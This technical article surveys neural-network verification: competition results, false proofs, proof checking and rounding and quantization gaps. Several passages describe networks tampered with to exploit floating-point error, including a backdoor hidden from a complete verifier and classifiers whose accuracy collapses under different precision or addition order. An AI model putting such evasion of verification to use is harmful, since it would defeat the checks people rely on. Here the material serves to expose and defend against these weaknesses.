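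**Branch and bound with a time limit.** If the cheap bounds don't settle the question, a complete verifier takes over. Marabou needs only the two files:

```
./Marabou classifier.onnx image17.vnnlib
```

α,β-CROWN usually reads the file names, the time limit and its other options from a settings file. The time limit largely determines the cost of a test campaign, because every case that the verifier can't settle uses all of it. On Konstantin Kaulen's narrower CIFAR-10 network for radius 2/255, 658 of the 10,000 images timed out at 1,000 seconds each, which adds up to 183 hours of machine time without a single verdict. It saves time to run all the images with a short limit first and then only the remaining ones with a longer limit.

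For thousands of small cases, a server with many CPU cores may finish sooner or cost less than a GPU. König points out that a CPU-based verifier can work on a separate case on each core, whereas a GPU-based one normally uses the whole card for one case.

A verifier returns "unsat" if it proved the property and "sat" if it found a violation. Along with this result, the record should include the network and property files, the verifier's commit and settings, the hardware, and whether the verifier calculated with 32-bit or 64-bit numbers, since all of these details can affect the result.

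The engineer checks any counterexample by running the reported input through the ONNX file with ONNX Runtime, a standard program for executing such files. The input must lie inside the allowed set, and the network must choose a wrong class. The 2026 competition applied this test with fixed software versions and no tolerance on the input. If the input was valid but the output fell short of a violation by no more than 0.0001, the tool still received its points, but the counterexample could not overturn another tool's proof. In practice, such a near miss should count as a failure, because the class could change on a machine that rounds differently.

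### When the answer is "unknown"

The right response to "unknown" depends on its cause, which the verifier's log usually shows. If the verifier does not support one of the network's operations, a simpler export or a different tool may solve the problem. If the GPU ran out of memory, the verifier can process fewer cases at a time. If the verifier ran out of time, a longer run is justified when the lowest remaining bound is close to zero and still rising, for example at −0.02. If that bound is still −50 after thousands of splits, more time almost certainly won't help, and the remaining options are to try a smaller radius or use a network trained for certification.

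A second verifier often solves problems that the first did not. König ran five CPU-based verifiers on 2,500 robustness problems for CIFAR-10 ReLU networks, allowing an hour per problem. The best one, Neurify, solved 915, and the next, VeriNet, solved 841. Running both for half an hour each per problem solved 963. Auto-Verify automates combining verifiers in this way, but it is a small project, with one maintainer and 28 downloads a week according to DepScope's *auto-verify*.

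If the verifier cannot prove a property over the whole input set, it may still prove it over a smaller one. A proof for one radius also covers every smaller radius, so the engineer can search by bisection. If the verifier succeeds at 0.01 and fails at 0.02, the engineer tries 0.015 next. For 8-bit images, only whole brightness steps matter, so a proof at 1.5/255 adds nothing to one at 1/255. When the inputs are physical quantities, dividing the region by hand is often better. If the verifier proves the property for speeds up to 900 feet per second but cannot settle it for higher speeds, the operator can restrict the system to the proved range.

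Any report of the results should give the number of cases that stay unknown as a separate figure.

### The 2026 competition

The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) has taken place every year since 2020. In 2026 eleven teams entered thirteen tools, up from seven tools in the final 2025 results. The organizers ran every tool on rented Amazon servers, and each team chose one of three equally priced machines. One had 64 virtual processors and no GPU, and the other two had fewer processors and a GPU. Ten tools, including the top eight, ran on the machine with the newer GPU, which has 24 gigabytes of memory.

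The main track had 24 benchmarks with 467 networks and 3,373 instances, each consisting of a network, a property and a time limit. An extended track had 245 instances from six benchmarks that fewer than half of the participants had voted for. Within each benchmark, the tool with the most points received a score of 100 and the others were scored in proportion, so the maximum total in the main track was 2,400. Tools earned no extra points for answering before the time limit.

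| Rank and tool | Score | Solved | Counterexamples | Proofs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 3,164 | 1,182 | 1,982 |
| 2. Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 3,108 | 1,161 | 1,947 |
| 3. PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 2,679 | 1,093 | 1,586 |
| 4. NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 2,637 | 998 | 1,639 |
| 5. NNV | 1,149.5 | 1,991 | 963 | 1,028 |
| 6. CORA | 1,055.5 | 1,776 | 898 | 878 |
| 7. Bright | 1,000.5 | 2,048 | 1,022 | 1,026 |
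| 8. n2v | 984.5 | 1,677 | 1,045 | 632 |
| 9. SuperSimple | 665.3 | 1,551 | 1,007 | 544 |

Ranking tools by score can give a different order from ranking them by instances solved, because the benchmarks vary so much in size. The sentence-classification benchmark safeNLP supplies 1,080 of the 3,373 instances, all on networks with about 4,000 parameters, while cersyve, a benchmark on safety certificates for controllers, supplies 12. If the best tool solves everything in both, one cersyve instance adds as much to a tool's score as 90 from safeNLP. Bright solved more instances than NNV but entered fewer benchmarks and finished two places lower.

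Results on the benchmark most like a team's own network are a better guide to choosing a tool than the totals. The organizers publish the result files and scoring scripts for this comparison. They have also released the evaluation platform, so a team can rerun the tools on its own server. This openness is especially important because several organizers enter tools themselves.

### Vibecheck: a verifier written by an AI agent

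Vibecheck came second in its first year. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University created it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, mostly using the model Opus 4.8. It combines methods that took the field years to develop, including zonotopes, star sets, mixed-integer programming and optimized slopes, with a GPU-based branch-and-bound solver that its developers think may be new. It solved only 56 fewer instances than α,β-CROWN in the main track and scored 574 to α,β-CROWN's 600 in the extended track. An older CPU-only verifier from the same university, nnenum, solved 1,378 instances in the main track.

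This result shows that writing a competitive verifier no longer takes a specialist team several years. The conditions were favourable, though, because the algorithms were already published and the agent's code could be tested against published benchmarks and results from earlier competitions.

People may not have read Vibecheck's code closely, so users have to decide how far to trust it. The competition organizers marked none of its answers wrong and one of α,β-CROWN's. That is good evidence for Vibecheck, but a false "proved" goes unnoticed unless another tool finds a counterexample. Users may also want to check whether Vibecheck needs Gurobi, because the competition report lists no paid software for it in one place and Gurobi in another.

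### SuperSimple: what a newcomer gets

Konstantin Kaulen entered SuperSimple as a deliberately minimal baseline. It runs a PGD attack, then uses auto_LiRPA to compute CROWN and α-CROWN bounds, and stops without an answer if these are inconclusive. It doesn't use branch and bound, and it ran without a GPU. A newcomer could write something similar in a few days.

SuperSimple solved 1,551 instances (46%). It found 1,007 counterexamples, 85% as many as α,β-CROWN, but only 544 proofs, 27% as many. A simple attack therefore offers most of the benefit to someone who mainly wants to find failures, but anyone who needs guarantees will usually need branch and bound.

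Kaulen also intends SuperSimple to test the benchmarks. If such a simple program solves nearly all of a benchmark, the benchmark is no longer useful for comparing good verifiers.

### What the competition leaves out

Cullen and colleagues point out that the competition leaves out randomized smoothing and Lipschitz networks, so no common test compares their computing requirements and results with those of bound propagation. They would like comparisons to cover computing time, memory and how well the work can run in parallel. Smoothing needs little more memory than the model itself, while bound propagation needs much more, so which one is easier to run depends partly on the user's hardware.

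The rankings also reflect expert use, since teams see the benchmarks in advance and can choose settings for each. NeuralSAT's developers don't tune it this way, yet it solved 2,637 instances (78%), which suggests that a good verifier can do well with its default settings. However, the organizers marked 94 of its answers as wrong or lacking a valid counterexample.

König ran eight verifiers with their default settings on MNIST and CIFAR-10 classifiers, and no tool was best everywhere. α,β-CROWN led on MNIST ReLU networks, solving 2,247 of 2,500 problems. On CIFAR-10 ReLU networks it solved 1,828, while BaDNB, which had not entered the 2022 competition, solved 2,332. On MNIST networks with tanh activations, VeriNet solved 556 of 600 problems on a single CPU core, while α,β-CROWN solved 319 on a GPU. The software dates from around 2022 and the graphics cards had only 11 gigabytes of memory,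 so the results no longer describe how these tools perform, but they show that choosing a tool by its overall rank can mislead.

Few of the networks are close to commercial size. The largest is VGG-16, an image classifier from 2014 with 138 million parameters, which is used in 18 of the 3,373 instances. The vision transformers have fewer than 80,000 parameters, whereas the language models behind chat assistants have billions. A near-maximum score is therefore weak evidence that a tool can handle a company's production model.

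### Funding and the case for an audited library

Research grants pay for most of this software. Ecosyste.ms' *auto_LiRPA* reproduces the library's list of supporters: the US National Science Foundation, the AI2050 programme of the philanthropy Schmidt Sciences, an institute for scientific software at Georgia Tech, the Toyota Research Institute and MathWorks. MathWorks and SafeIntelligence paid the competition's computing costs, and some of its organizers have funding from US military research agencies and the German Research Foundation.

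Grants mostly fund new methods, and the people who write the code tend to be students who move on. auto_LiRPA lists two team leaders, ten other current developers and thirteen past ones. A company that depends on such a package for years should plan to maintain its own copy or pay someone to do so.

Cullen and colleagues argue that certification research is still technically immature, and that its guarantees are useless unless developers can build them into deployed code. They propose a shared, open code base modelled on OpenDP, a library for differential privacy (a way to publish statistics without revealing individuals' data). Contributions to OpenDP must pass a strict review of both the code and the mathematical proof behind it. Its developers prefer methods they can implement reliably and test over the newest ones. Work on practical privacy software exposed problems that were missing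 from the theory, such as attacks that exploit rounding errors.

An audited library would always lag behind the leading verifiers, so it would prove fewer properties. That is often worth accepting for a safety-critical system, because an engineer can work around an "unknown" result but not a false proof. The competition already provides some of what such a library would need, including common file formats, a public test platform and known hard cases, but it doesn't include code review. Vibecheck strengthens the case for an audit because it shows that an AI agent can now produce a fast verifier in weeks, which makes careful review the slower part of the work.

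## Checking that the verifier is right

Checking a counterexample takes one run of the network, but a "proved" answer has no equally quick check. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) attributes the difference to the NP-hardness of verification. Most computer scientists believe that some true properties have no short proof. In practice, users therefore trust the verifier, but several leading verifiers have reported false properties as proved.

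### A perfect score that was wrong

In the 2023 competition, Marabou returned "proved" for every problem in a benchmark of vision transformers. Zhou and colleagues report that these results later turned out to be unsound because of problems in how Marabou used an external solver. No other tool in the competition had found a counterexample to any of the properties, so comparing the tools' results did not expose the error.

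The benchmark's design made such an error hard to notice. Its creators, the α,β-CROWN team, had removed the images that simple bounds could certify and most of those for which a strong attack found an adversarial example. On the remaining problems, a program that always answered "proved" would have done as well as Marabou.

The 2026 competition included the same benchmark. ACT, a verifier from the University of New South Wales, returned "proved" on all 200 problems, while α,β-CROWN, the next best, proved 123. Ladner and colleagues list no wrong answers for ACT on this benchmark. Its answers may be correct, but the published results don't confirm them.

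### SoundnessBench

Zhou and colleagues created SoundnessBench, the set of networks with planted counterexamples described earlier, to expose false proofs without relying on a second verifier. For each of the 26 networks, they drew twenty random inputs of 10 to 75 numbers. They planted counterexamples for ten of the inputs but not the other ten, so that developers could not assume every property in the set was false. Each planted counterexample changes every input number by at least 98% of the radius, which places it near a corner of the allowed box.

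Training a network to misclassify the planted inputs conflicts with training it to resist attacks everywhere else, so Zhou and colleagues made two adjustments. They stopped raising the wrong class's score once it led by 0.01, because a larger lead made the planted input easier for attacks to find. They also trained on the attack results from the last 300 rounds together, since correcting only the newest result tended to undo earlier corrections. When they used only the newest result on one type of network, no planted counterexample stayed hidden.

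They then attacked the finished networks with 1,000 random restarts of 5,000 steps each, and with AutoAttack. The attacks missed 206 of the 260 planted counterexamples. On one network with radius 0.5, the planted inputs were on average only 0.00026 away from inputs the network classified correctly.

Three verifiers gave false proofs, including α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT. When splitting on neurons, these two each "proved" all ten properties with hidden counterexamples on two networks with average pooling, a layer that replaces blocks of neighbouring values with their averages. Both relied on the auto_LiRPA library for their bounds. The library calculated bounds as if the distance from one block to the next always equalled the width of a block, and gave wrong bounds without a warning when the two differed. Its developers fixed the error after receiving the test cases.

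The 2023 version of Marabou gave 29 false proofs, 10 on a network with tanh activations and 19 on two vision transformers. Its developers suspect the connection to Gurobi's solver for quadratic problems, but the exact cause is unknown. PyRAT and the 2024 version of Marabou gave no false proofs, but neither could process the transformers.

Passing this test is only weak evidence that a verifier is sound. Zhou and colleagues deliberately broke α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT by making them discard a random share of the new cases at each step of branch and bound. On four networks, the first false proof appeared only when that share reached 38% to 45%, so a verifier that discarded a third of them would have passed the test on all four.

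### Wrong answers in the 2026 competition

Ladner and colleagues count wrong answers and missing counterexamples together. The table breaks down their totals by benchmark. The SAT ReLU benchmark consists of 100 networks that encode logic puzzles, and its author knows the answer to each puzzle in advance.

| Tool | Wrong answer or missing counterexample | Benchmarks | Reported cause |
|---|---|---|---|
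| Agate | 955 | 17 benchmarks | bug in the code that writes counterexamples |
| NeuralSAT | 94 | safeNLP 86, SoundnessBench 8 | none given |
| nnenum | 58 | safeNLP 54, malware classifiers 2, ACAS Xu 1, cersyve 1 | none given |
| SuperSimple | 14 | SAT ReLU | none given |
| ACT | 10 | sheared digits 7, ACAS Xu 3 | none given |
| SobolBox | 2 | image generators | none given |
| CORA | 1 | SAT ReLU | none given |
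| α,β-CROWN | 1 | SoundnessBench | none given |

These totals do not show how many false proofs each tool gave. Agate's developer explains that a last-minute bug made its counterexamples invalid, which is harmless to a user who replays them. NeuralSAT's 94 could be the same kind of failure or include dozens of false proofs. Anyone who relies on NeuralSAT or nnenum would need to look up the individual cases in the published result files to find out how many were false proofs.

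Penalties for wrong answers strongly affect the scores. On safeNLP, NeuralSAT earned 9,630 points for 963 correct answers but lost 12,900 for 86 wrong ones, so it scored zero on that benchmark. If it had returned "unknown" instead of all 94 of its wrong answers, it would have finished ahead of PyRAT.

A tool that answers correctly with probability p can expect

10p − 150(1 − p) = 160p − 150 points,

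while "unknown" earns nothing. Guessing therefore pays only if p is above 0.9375, or 93.75%.

This calculation assumes that the organizers notice every wrong answer, but a false "proved" is normally penalized only if another tool finds a counterexample. If other tools find one for only half of the false properties, guessing "proved" gains points on average when more than 87.5% of the properties are true. On a benchmark with no known counterexamples, it always gains points.

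SobolBox relies on sampling instead of proof, but the organizers still credited it with 204 proofs and marked only two of its answers wrong. On the image generators, it received credit for nine proofs, one more than any other tool. Ladner and colleagues name mandatory proofs for "unsat" answers as a long-term goal.

### Counterexamples at the edge

Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that broke the limits in the property file by up to a small tolerance, to allow for rounding. Suppose x lies between 0 and 1, and the output 1.00005 − x must stay positive. The property is true, because the smallest output is 0.00005. But a tolerance of 0.0001 on the input allows x = 1.0001, which gives a negative output. Under the old rule, the organizers could have accepted both a correct proof and this "counterexample".

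The stricter 2026 rule allows no tolerance on the input, so it rejects x = 1.0001. But it still accepts an output within 0.0001 of a violation, such as the 0.00005 at x = 1. Although the property is true, a tool that submits x = 1 as a counterexample therefore gets full points, just like a tool that proves the property.

This seems to have happened in the extended track. On 50 problems about adaptive cruise control, α,β-CROWN received credit for 34 proofs, and Vibecheck and PyRAT for 17 counterexamples each. Since 34 and 17 add up to 51, at least one problem has both a credited proof and a credited counterexample. The tolerance is the likely explanation.

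Ladner and colleagues call the rule a compromise. ONNX Runtime, which the organizers use to check counterexamples, also rounds, so its output can differ from the exact result that many verifiers analyze. Fixing the software version makes the verdict repeatable, but it doesn't establish which result is correct when the output is this close to the limit.

### Rounding inside the verifier

Most verifiers prove theorems about exact arithmetic but do their own calculations in rounded arithmetic. A 32-bit floating-point number, for example, holds about seven significant digits, so adding 1 to 100,000,000 gives 100,000,000 again. If the true lower bound on a margin is slightly negative, rounding can make the computed bound slightly positive, and the verifier then reports an invalid proof. Linear-programming solvers add to the problem because they treat a constraint as satisfied if it is violated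 by no more than a small tolerance.

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that an attacker can exploit floating-point error in verification. They tested MIPVerify, a complete verifier that uses Gurobi, on MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks trained to resist attacks. For some images that MIPVerify reported as robust, they found altered versions within the allowed set that the network misclassified. Different ways of computing the same convolution round differently, so each method needed its own altered images. An attacker who could also choose the network could get false proofs from CROWN.

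In 2021 Dániel Zombori's group used rounding errors to hide a backdoor from a complete verifier. A backdoor is a secret trigger that changes a network's answer. Very small random changes to the weights stopped this attack, but the group expected that others were possible.

For engineers who train and verify their own networks, the main concern is bounds barely above zero, which they can count by recording all the bounds. This is not enough for a network from an untrusted supplier, who can design it to produce large rounding errors. Jia and Rinard argue that adjusting a verifier's settings can't fix this problem.

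### Outward rounding and cross-checks

**Outward rounding** makes interval calculations safe by rounding lower limits down and upper limits up. To three decimal places, 2/3 becomes the range 0.666 to 0.667, which contains the exact value. The bounds are slightly looser and take longer to compute. PyRAT offers this protection on CPUs but does not guarantee it on GPUs. According to Jia and Rinard, the method works for ordinary sums of products, but in 2020 nobody had studied how well it would work for faster convolution algorithms. Solvers that calculate exactly also existed then, but they were slow and nobody had applied them to neural networks.

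Outward rounding does nothing about programming errors. The faulty average-pooling bounds in auto_LiRPA would have been just as wrong with perfect rounding.

**Running a second verifier** can catch such errors, but it requires another full run. The two tools should share as little code as possible. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT produced the same false proofs because both used auto_LiRPA, so their matching results were not evidence of correctness. PyRAT, which uses zonotopes, did not produce these false proofs. The second tool also has to be able to solve the problem, and for the hardest problems there may be only one tool that can.

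Comparing bounds with actual runs of the network is much faster. If a verifier computes that a neuron's value lies between 0 and 2, and an allowed input gives 2.3, the bound is wrong. ACT makes this comparison automatically for sampled inputs. Passing the check doesn't prove that a bound is correct, and ACT still gave ten answers that the organizers marked wrong.

### Proofs that a small program can check

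A verifier can also output a proof, which a separate program called a proof checker confirms step by step. The user then has to trust only the checker, which can be short and doesn't need to be fast. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) argues that directly proving a mature verifier correct would be nearly infeasible because it is a complex library that runs on several platforms.

For ReLU networks, the proof is divided into the same cases the verifier used. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) describes it as a tree in which each branch ends in a case with a list of multipliers. The multipliers combine the linear conditions of that case into an obvious contradiction. The Farkas lemma, a theorem about linear inequalities, guarantees that such multipliers exist whenever the conditions have no solution.

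The earlier two-neuron network is a convenient example. When both sums are at least 0, its output is y = 2.5 − 2x₁. A counterexample in this case has to satisfy two conditions:

2.5 − 2x₁ ≤ 0 (the output is not positive)

x₁ − 1 ≤ 0 (the input is in the allowed set)

With multipliers 1 and 2, the left-hand sides add up to 2.5 − 2x₁ + 2x₁ − 2 = 0.5. The conditions therefore require 0.5 ≤ 0, so this case contains no counterexample. Finding good multipliers may take a sophisticated solver, but checking them takes only multiplication, addition and comparison. The checker also has to confirm that the cases cover every allowed input and that any approximation, such as the line used as an upper bound on a ReLU, is valid.

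The checker can use exact fractions, so the check involves no rounding even if the solver that found the multipliers used rounded numbers. *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025) proves that the time to check one such contradiction grows linearly with the number of non-zero coefficients and the length of the fractions. *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) extends the idea to individual bounds and cutting planes, so a verifier can justify each one separately. Both papers demonstrate their methods on small worked examples, so they don't show how the methods perform on large networks.

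The main drawback of a complete proof is its size. It grows with the number of cases, which can grow exponentially with the number of neurons. Clip-and-Verify, for instance, needed 5.3 million cases on its benchmark of stable controllers. If each case required 1,000 multipliers of eight bytes each, the proofs would take up 42 gigabytes.

Few verifiers can produce proofs of their results. Marabou can produce them for several piecewise-linear activations, but Cordeiro and colleagues point out that its proof checker is part of Marabou. Other researchers have since written a separate checker and proved it correct in the same language. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* calls it the first certified proof checker for neural network verification.

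*PICID* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) combines Marabou with a solver for logical formulas and writes its proofs in Alethe, a standard format that an independent checker can read. The proofs also help the search, because PICID uses each contradiction to identify combinations of neuron states to avoid later. It produced valid proofs in the vast majority of tests and clearly outperformed earlier tools that produce comparable proofs.

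Proof-producing tools are most practical for small networks. A team could use a fast verifier to find failures and choose a radius, then turn on proof production and verify again the few properties that a safety argument depends on. The checker should read the network file with its own code, because otherwise an error like the one in auto_LiRPA could lead to a valid proof about the wrong network.

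### A certifier with a machine-checked proof

Lipschitz certificates need so little code that Tobler and colleagues could prove an entire certifier correct. They wrote it in Dafny, a language in which programmers state what each routine must guarantee and a tool checks the proof. The certifier calculates with exact fractions.

The work exposed three faults in the original certifier for GloRo networks from Klas Leino's group. One made it underestimate the Lipschitz constants of networks with small weights. Tobler and colleagues rescaled the weights of an ordinary MNIST network, leaving its behaviour essentially unchanged. The original certifier then reported a certified accuracy of 98.42% at an l2 radius of 1.58, although they found adversarial examples for 8,682 of the images it had certified.

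Another fault made the old program certify, at any radius, any input that received equal scores for all classes. Such an input is on the boundary between classes, so the smallest change can alter the answer. The third fault was a rounding error that made the program compute a Lipschitz constant of zero for extremely small weights and certify everything.

The original method would be unsafe even without these bugs, because its estimate of the Lipschitz constant approaches the true value from below. If it stops at 0.9 when the true constant is 1, every certified radius is 11% too large. The Dafny program's estimate approaches the constant from above, so stopping early makes the radius too small instead.

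The safer program's certified accuracy was 95.40% on an MNIST network at radius 0.3 and 35.95% on a CIFAR-10 network at radius 0.141, only 0.01 and 0.22 percentage points lower than the old program's. Computing the Lipschitz bounds on a laptop took 17 minutes for the MNIST network and 19 hours for the CIFAR-10 one. After that, each output took about 8 milliseconds.

The program accepts only fully connected ReLU networks without bias terms, and the CIFAR-10 network of this kind classified just 57.7% of unaltered images correctly. The proof assumes a few standard mathematical facts, so users have to trust those and Dafny itself. It also treats the network's calculations as exact, which they are not on real hardware. Extending this approach to a full branch-and-bound verifier would be a much larger task, since proving a program correct takes roughly ten times the effort of writing it.

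## From the verified model to the running program

Most verifiers prove a property of a network that uses exact arithmetic. The program that runs in a car or a phone rounds after almost every operation, adds numbers in whatever order suits the hardware, and often stores the weights in fewer bits. A proof about the exact network may not hold for this program. Cordeiro and colleagues call the difference between the two the implementation gap.

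A sum of three numbers is enough to show it:

2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴.

The exact value of 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ is 1. In single precision (32 bits), 2²⁴ + 1 rounds to 2²⁴, so a program that works from left to right gets 0. In double precision (64 bits), the same program gets 1. A single-precision program also gets 1 if it subtracts 2²⁴ before adding 1.

A network's layers compute long sums, and the ONNX file that a verifier reads does not fix the order of the additions. Parallel processors split up a sum and may combine the parts differently from one run to the next. The runtime, the software that executes the network, may switch between algorithms for the same convolution or merge neighbouring layers. A compiler might replace ((0.1x + 0.3) − 0.1)/√1 with 0.1x + 0.2, which is the same function in exact arithmetic but rounds differently.

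Rounding can break a property that is easy to prove in exact arithmetic. The activation function SoftSign, x/(1 + |x|), never decreases as x grows, but in single precision it sometimes does. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) gives an example where it returns 0.9375 at x = 15 but about 0.93749994 at x = 15.000003.

### Networks altered to exploit the gap

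*No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of soundness. A theoretically sound verifier gives correct bounds on the exact output. A practically sound verifier gives correct bounds on every output the deployed program can produce. The paper proves that theoretical soundness does not imply practical soundness.

The proof concerns interval arithmetic with outward rounding, the usual way a verifier protects against its own rounding errors. If the verifier adds in the same order and precision as the program, its interval contains the program's result. If the program may add in any order, the interval will miss a possible result for some sums. For example, adding 1 + 1 + 2²⁴ from left to right in single precision is exact at every step, so the interval contains only 16,777,218. A program that starts with 2²⁴ loses each 1 to rounding and returns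 16,777,216.

A verifier could search for the order of addition that gives the smallest result, but simple rules such as adding the largest numbers first do not always find it. Szász and colleagues suspect that the search is NP-hard in general.

They then altered an MNIST classifier so that its behaviour depended on the precision or the order of its calculations. It classified 98.11% of the test images correctly in the intended setting and 0.11% in the other. For the order tests, they ran the networks in eight environments, one for each combination of software library (PyTorch or Flux), processor (CPU or GPU) and batch size (one or ten images). They also ran eight verifiers on the networks in ten configurations, including β-CROWN and the main methods in ERAN.

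| What the altered network responds to | Environments in which accuracy fell to 0.11% | Verifier configurations that detected it |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | every one with the targeted precision | 0 of 10 |
| Order, easiest test | 5 of 8 | 10 of 10 |
| Order, middle test | 1 of 8 | 4 of 10 |
| Order, hardest test | 0 of 8 | 0 of 10 |

In the easiest order test, changing the batch size from ten to one ruined the classifier, even on the same GPU with the same library. The failures in the precision test are the most worrying in practice, because teams often verify in one precision and deploy in another. The hardest order test is weaker evidence, since none of the eight environments used an addition order that triggered the bad behaviour. Szász and colleagues argue that verifiers should cover such orders anyway, because the orders a complex system might use are hard to list.

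### Networks nobody has tampered with

These results depend on weights designed to exploit rounding. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, looked for false certificates on ordinary networks as well. Murray tested the machine-checked Dafny certifier described earlier, which calculates exactly but assumes that the network does too.

On three untampered single-precision networks, Murray found false certificates only at l2 radii between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002. At the standard radii of 0.141 to 0.3, an attack on every certified test image found none. The attack could have missed some, but probably few, because rounding errors in these networks are tiny and most images pass the check with room to spare.

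In half precision (16 bits), the false certificates reached a larger radius, about 0.009, which is equivalent to changing one pixel by two brightness steps. The problem was worse still when Murray tampered with the weights. The changes lowered accuracy by less than two points, but the attack then refuted 24 certificates at the standard radius on MNIST, 204 on Fashion-MNIST and 370 on CIFAR-10 (7.9% of those issued for the CIFAR-10 network).

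At ordinary radii, rounding therefore poses little risk to an untampered network that runs in single precision. The earlier warning about untrusted suppliers still applies, because an exact-arithmetic certificate looks the same whether or not the network has been tampered with.

### Quantized and recompiled networks

Quantization represents each number as a small integer, usually 8 bits, multiplied by a scale. With a scale of 0.01, a weight of 0.237 becomes 24 × 0.01 = 0.24. This changes the weight much more than single-precision rounding does.

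*One Checkpoint, Four Converters* (Rane, 2026) converted five public models with four common tools and compared every decision with the original's. All 34 strict single-precision conversions reproduced every decision. An 8-bit version of the image classifier ResNet-50 changed 4.07% of decisions on 7,854 images but reduced accuracy by only 0.15 percentage points. It corrected 102 of the original's errors and introduced 114 new ones, so most of the changes did not show in the accuracy figure. On two networks designed for phones, 8-bit conversion reduced accuracy by between 2.57 and 84.25 points, which any test would reveal.

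An 8-bit converter also needs sample images to choose its quantization scales. Two versions of ResNet-50 made with the same tool but different samples classified 3.44% of images differently. A proof about a quantized network therefore applies only to the build that was verified.

Even a conversion labelled as 32-bit can change a network's decisions. One tool's default settings allow a shortened number format called TF32, which changed 9 of 7,854 decisions on one network. Replacing a kernel, the small program that carries out one operation on a GPU, can also change decisions. In *Understanding the Impact of Tolerance Threshold in Automated GPU Kernel Optimization*, Wang, Ni and colleagues (2026) installed faster kernels that had passed the usual accuracy tests, and at least one output changed in 55% of 2,739 trials. Usually very few outputs changed, but in the worst case a language model's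 score on a multiple-choice test fell from 67.0% to 5.5%.

Most of the changed decisions were near-ties between the original model's top two classes. In one of Rane's examples, the original gave a golden retriever a probability of 0.14 and a cocker spaniel 0.12, and the 8-bit version reversed the order. In *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2025) found that three unmodified compilers preserved every decision on samples of 100 test images. But when they searched for near-ties in 100 popular models, they found that compiling changed the answer for some input patterns in 31 of them. Inputs with a large proved margin should be much safer, but the size of that margin has to be known.

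### Three ways to close the gap

**Fixing the arithmetic.** If the program always performs its arithmetic in the same order and at the same precision, a verifier can follow each step, and its bounds are practically sound. This suits a small controller on a single processor core but is harder on GPUs. According to *TAO* (2025), libraries that make results exactly reproducible exist, but they slow the network down and take considerable engineering work. Other tools determine the order in which a given system adds numbers, which is information a verifier would need.

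Software verifiers can analyse a network's C code, including its rounding, but they are not ready for this yet. Manino and colleagues ran eight of them on 912 tasks, with networks of up to 170,000 parameters. On average, the tools gave a correct verdict on 11% of the tasks and a wrong one on 3%.

Integer arithmetic removes part of the problem, because integer addition is exact in any order unless a number overflows. The network's output still depends on how the hardware rescales and rounds between layers. Rane cites a test by Shin in which the same 8-bit model gave identical decisions on two kinds of hardware only if both used the same integer kernel. Specialised verifiers for quantized networks use logic solvers or integer programming.

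A team can also verify the original network and then bound how much the quantized network's outputs can differ from the original's. *Guaranteed Quantization Error Computation for Neural Network Model Compression* (2023) defines this error as the largest difference between the two networks' outputs over an input set. If the original's margin is at least 0.5 throughout the set and no score differs by more than 0.2, the quantized network's margin is at least 0.1. Murray notes that such methods usually treat both networks as exact, so rounding must be accounted for separately.

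**Demanding a larger margin.** Suppose a verifier proves that the exact margin is at least 0.020 for every allowed input, and rounding can move each score by at most 0.003. In the worst case the correct score falls by 0.003 and a rival's rises by 0.003, which leaves

0.020 − 2 × 0.003 = 0.014,

so the proof carries over to the program. If a shorter number format could move each score by 0.015, the margin might fall to −0.010 and the proof would not carry over. An engineer can build the allowance into an ordinary verification run by subtracting 0.006 from the constant in the correct class's score. A proof for this stricter network covers the rounded original.

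The difficult part is proving the 0.003, since it has to hold for every allowed input. Murray does this for fully connected ReLU networks with a Lipschitz certificate. An input passes if

m − L · r − (E₁ + E₂) > 0,

where m is the margin the program computes, L the Lipschitz constant of that margin and r the radius. E₁ bounds the effect of rounding at the input itself, and E₂ bounds it anywhere within the radius. With m = 1.2, L = 2, r = 0.5, E₁ = 0.03 and E₂ = 0.04, the result is 0.13 and the input passes. The error bounds hold for any order of addition, which avoids the search for the worst order. They also grow with the size of the numbers inside the network, so the certifier refused every image on Murray's tampered networks.

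The table shows how much this protection lowers certified accuracy, in percent. For the last column, Murray also ran each network in double precision and measured the size of its rounding errors and internal values, which tightens the bounds.

| Dataset and l2 radius | Exact arithmetic assumed | Rounding included | Rounding included, with measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 95.40 | 95.17 | 95.31 |
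| Fashion-MNIST, 0.25 | 79.54 | 78.47 | 79.08 |
| EMNIST-Balanced (letters and digits), 0.3 | 71.25 | 68.33 | 70.06 |
| CIFAR-10, 0.141 | 35.95 | 16.96 | 27.52 |

The loss is largest on CIFAR-10 because its images contain more numbers, which makes the rounding allowance large compared with the small radius. Including rounding in bound propagation reduced certification even more. On the same CIFAR-10 network, the share of images that ERAN's GPU verifier certified fell from 41.26% to 3.00%, for an l∞ box inside the l2 ball. In half precision, neither method certified anything.

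Murray proved the theory in the proof assistant Rocq, but the certifier is an ordinary Python program. The theory also assumes that each operation rounds according to the usual standard, which some accelerators and merged operations don't follow. This approach is still the most practical of the three remedies for single-precision networks of this kind, because the team doesn't have to control the order of every sum.

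### Guarantees for new inputs

Certified accuracy is measured on the test images. If new images come from the same source, the same verifier would certify about the same share of them. But the operator does not know which ones, so no new image has a guarantee until the verifier certifies it.

A certificate computed during operation starts from the image the system received, which an attacker may already have changed. But if every image within distance r of the received one gets the same class, and the attacker changed the original by at most r, then the original gets that class too. The attack therefore has not changed the answer, although the model may have misclassified the original.

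A property proved for a whole region of inputs needs no separate calculation for each new input. The ACAS Xu properties cover every input in their ranges, so the running system only has to check that its readings fall within those ranges. A global Lipschitz bound comes close to this for classifiers, because each new input then needs only a quick check.

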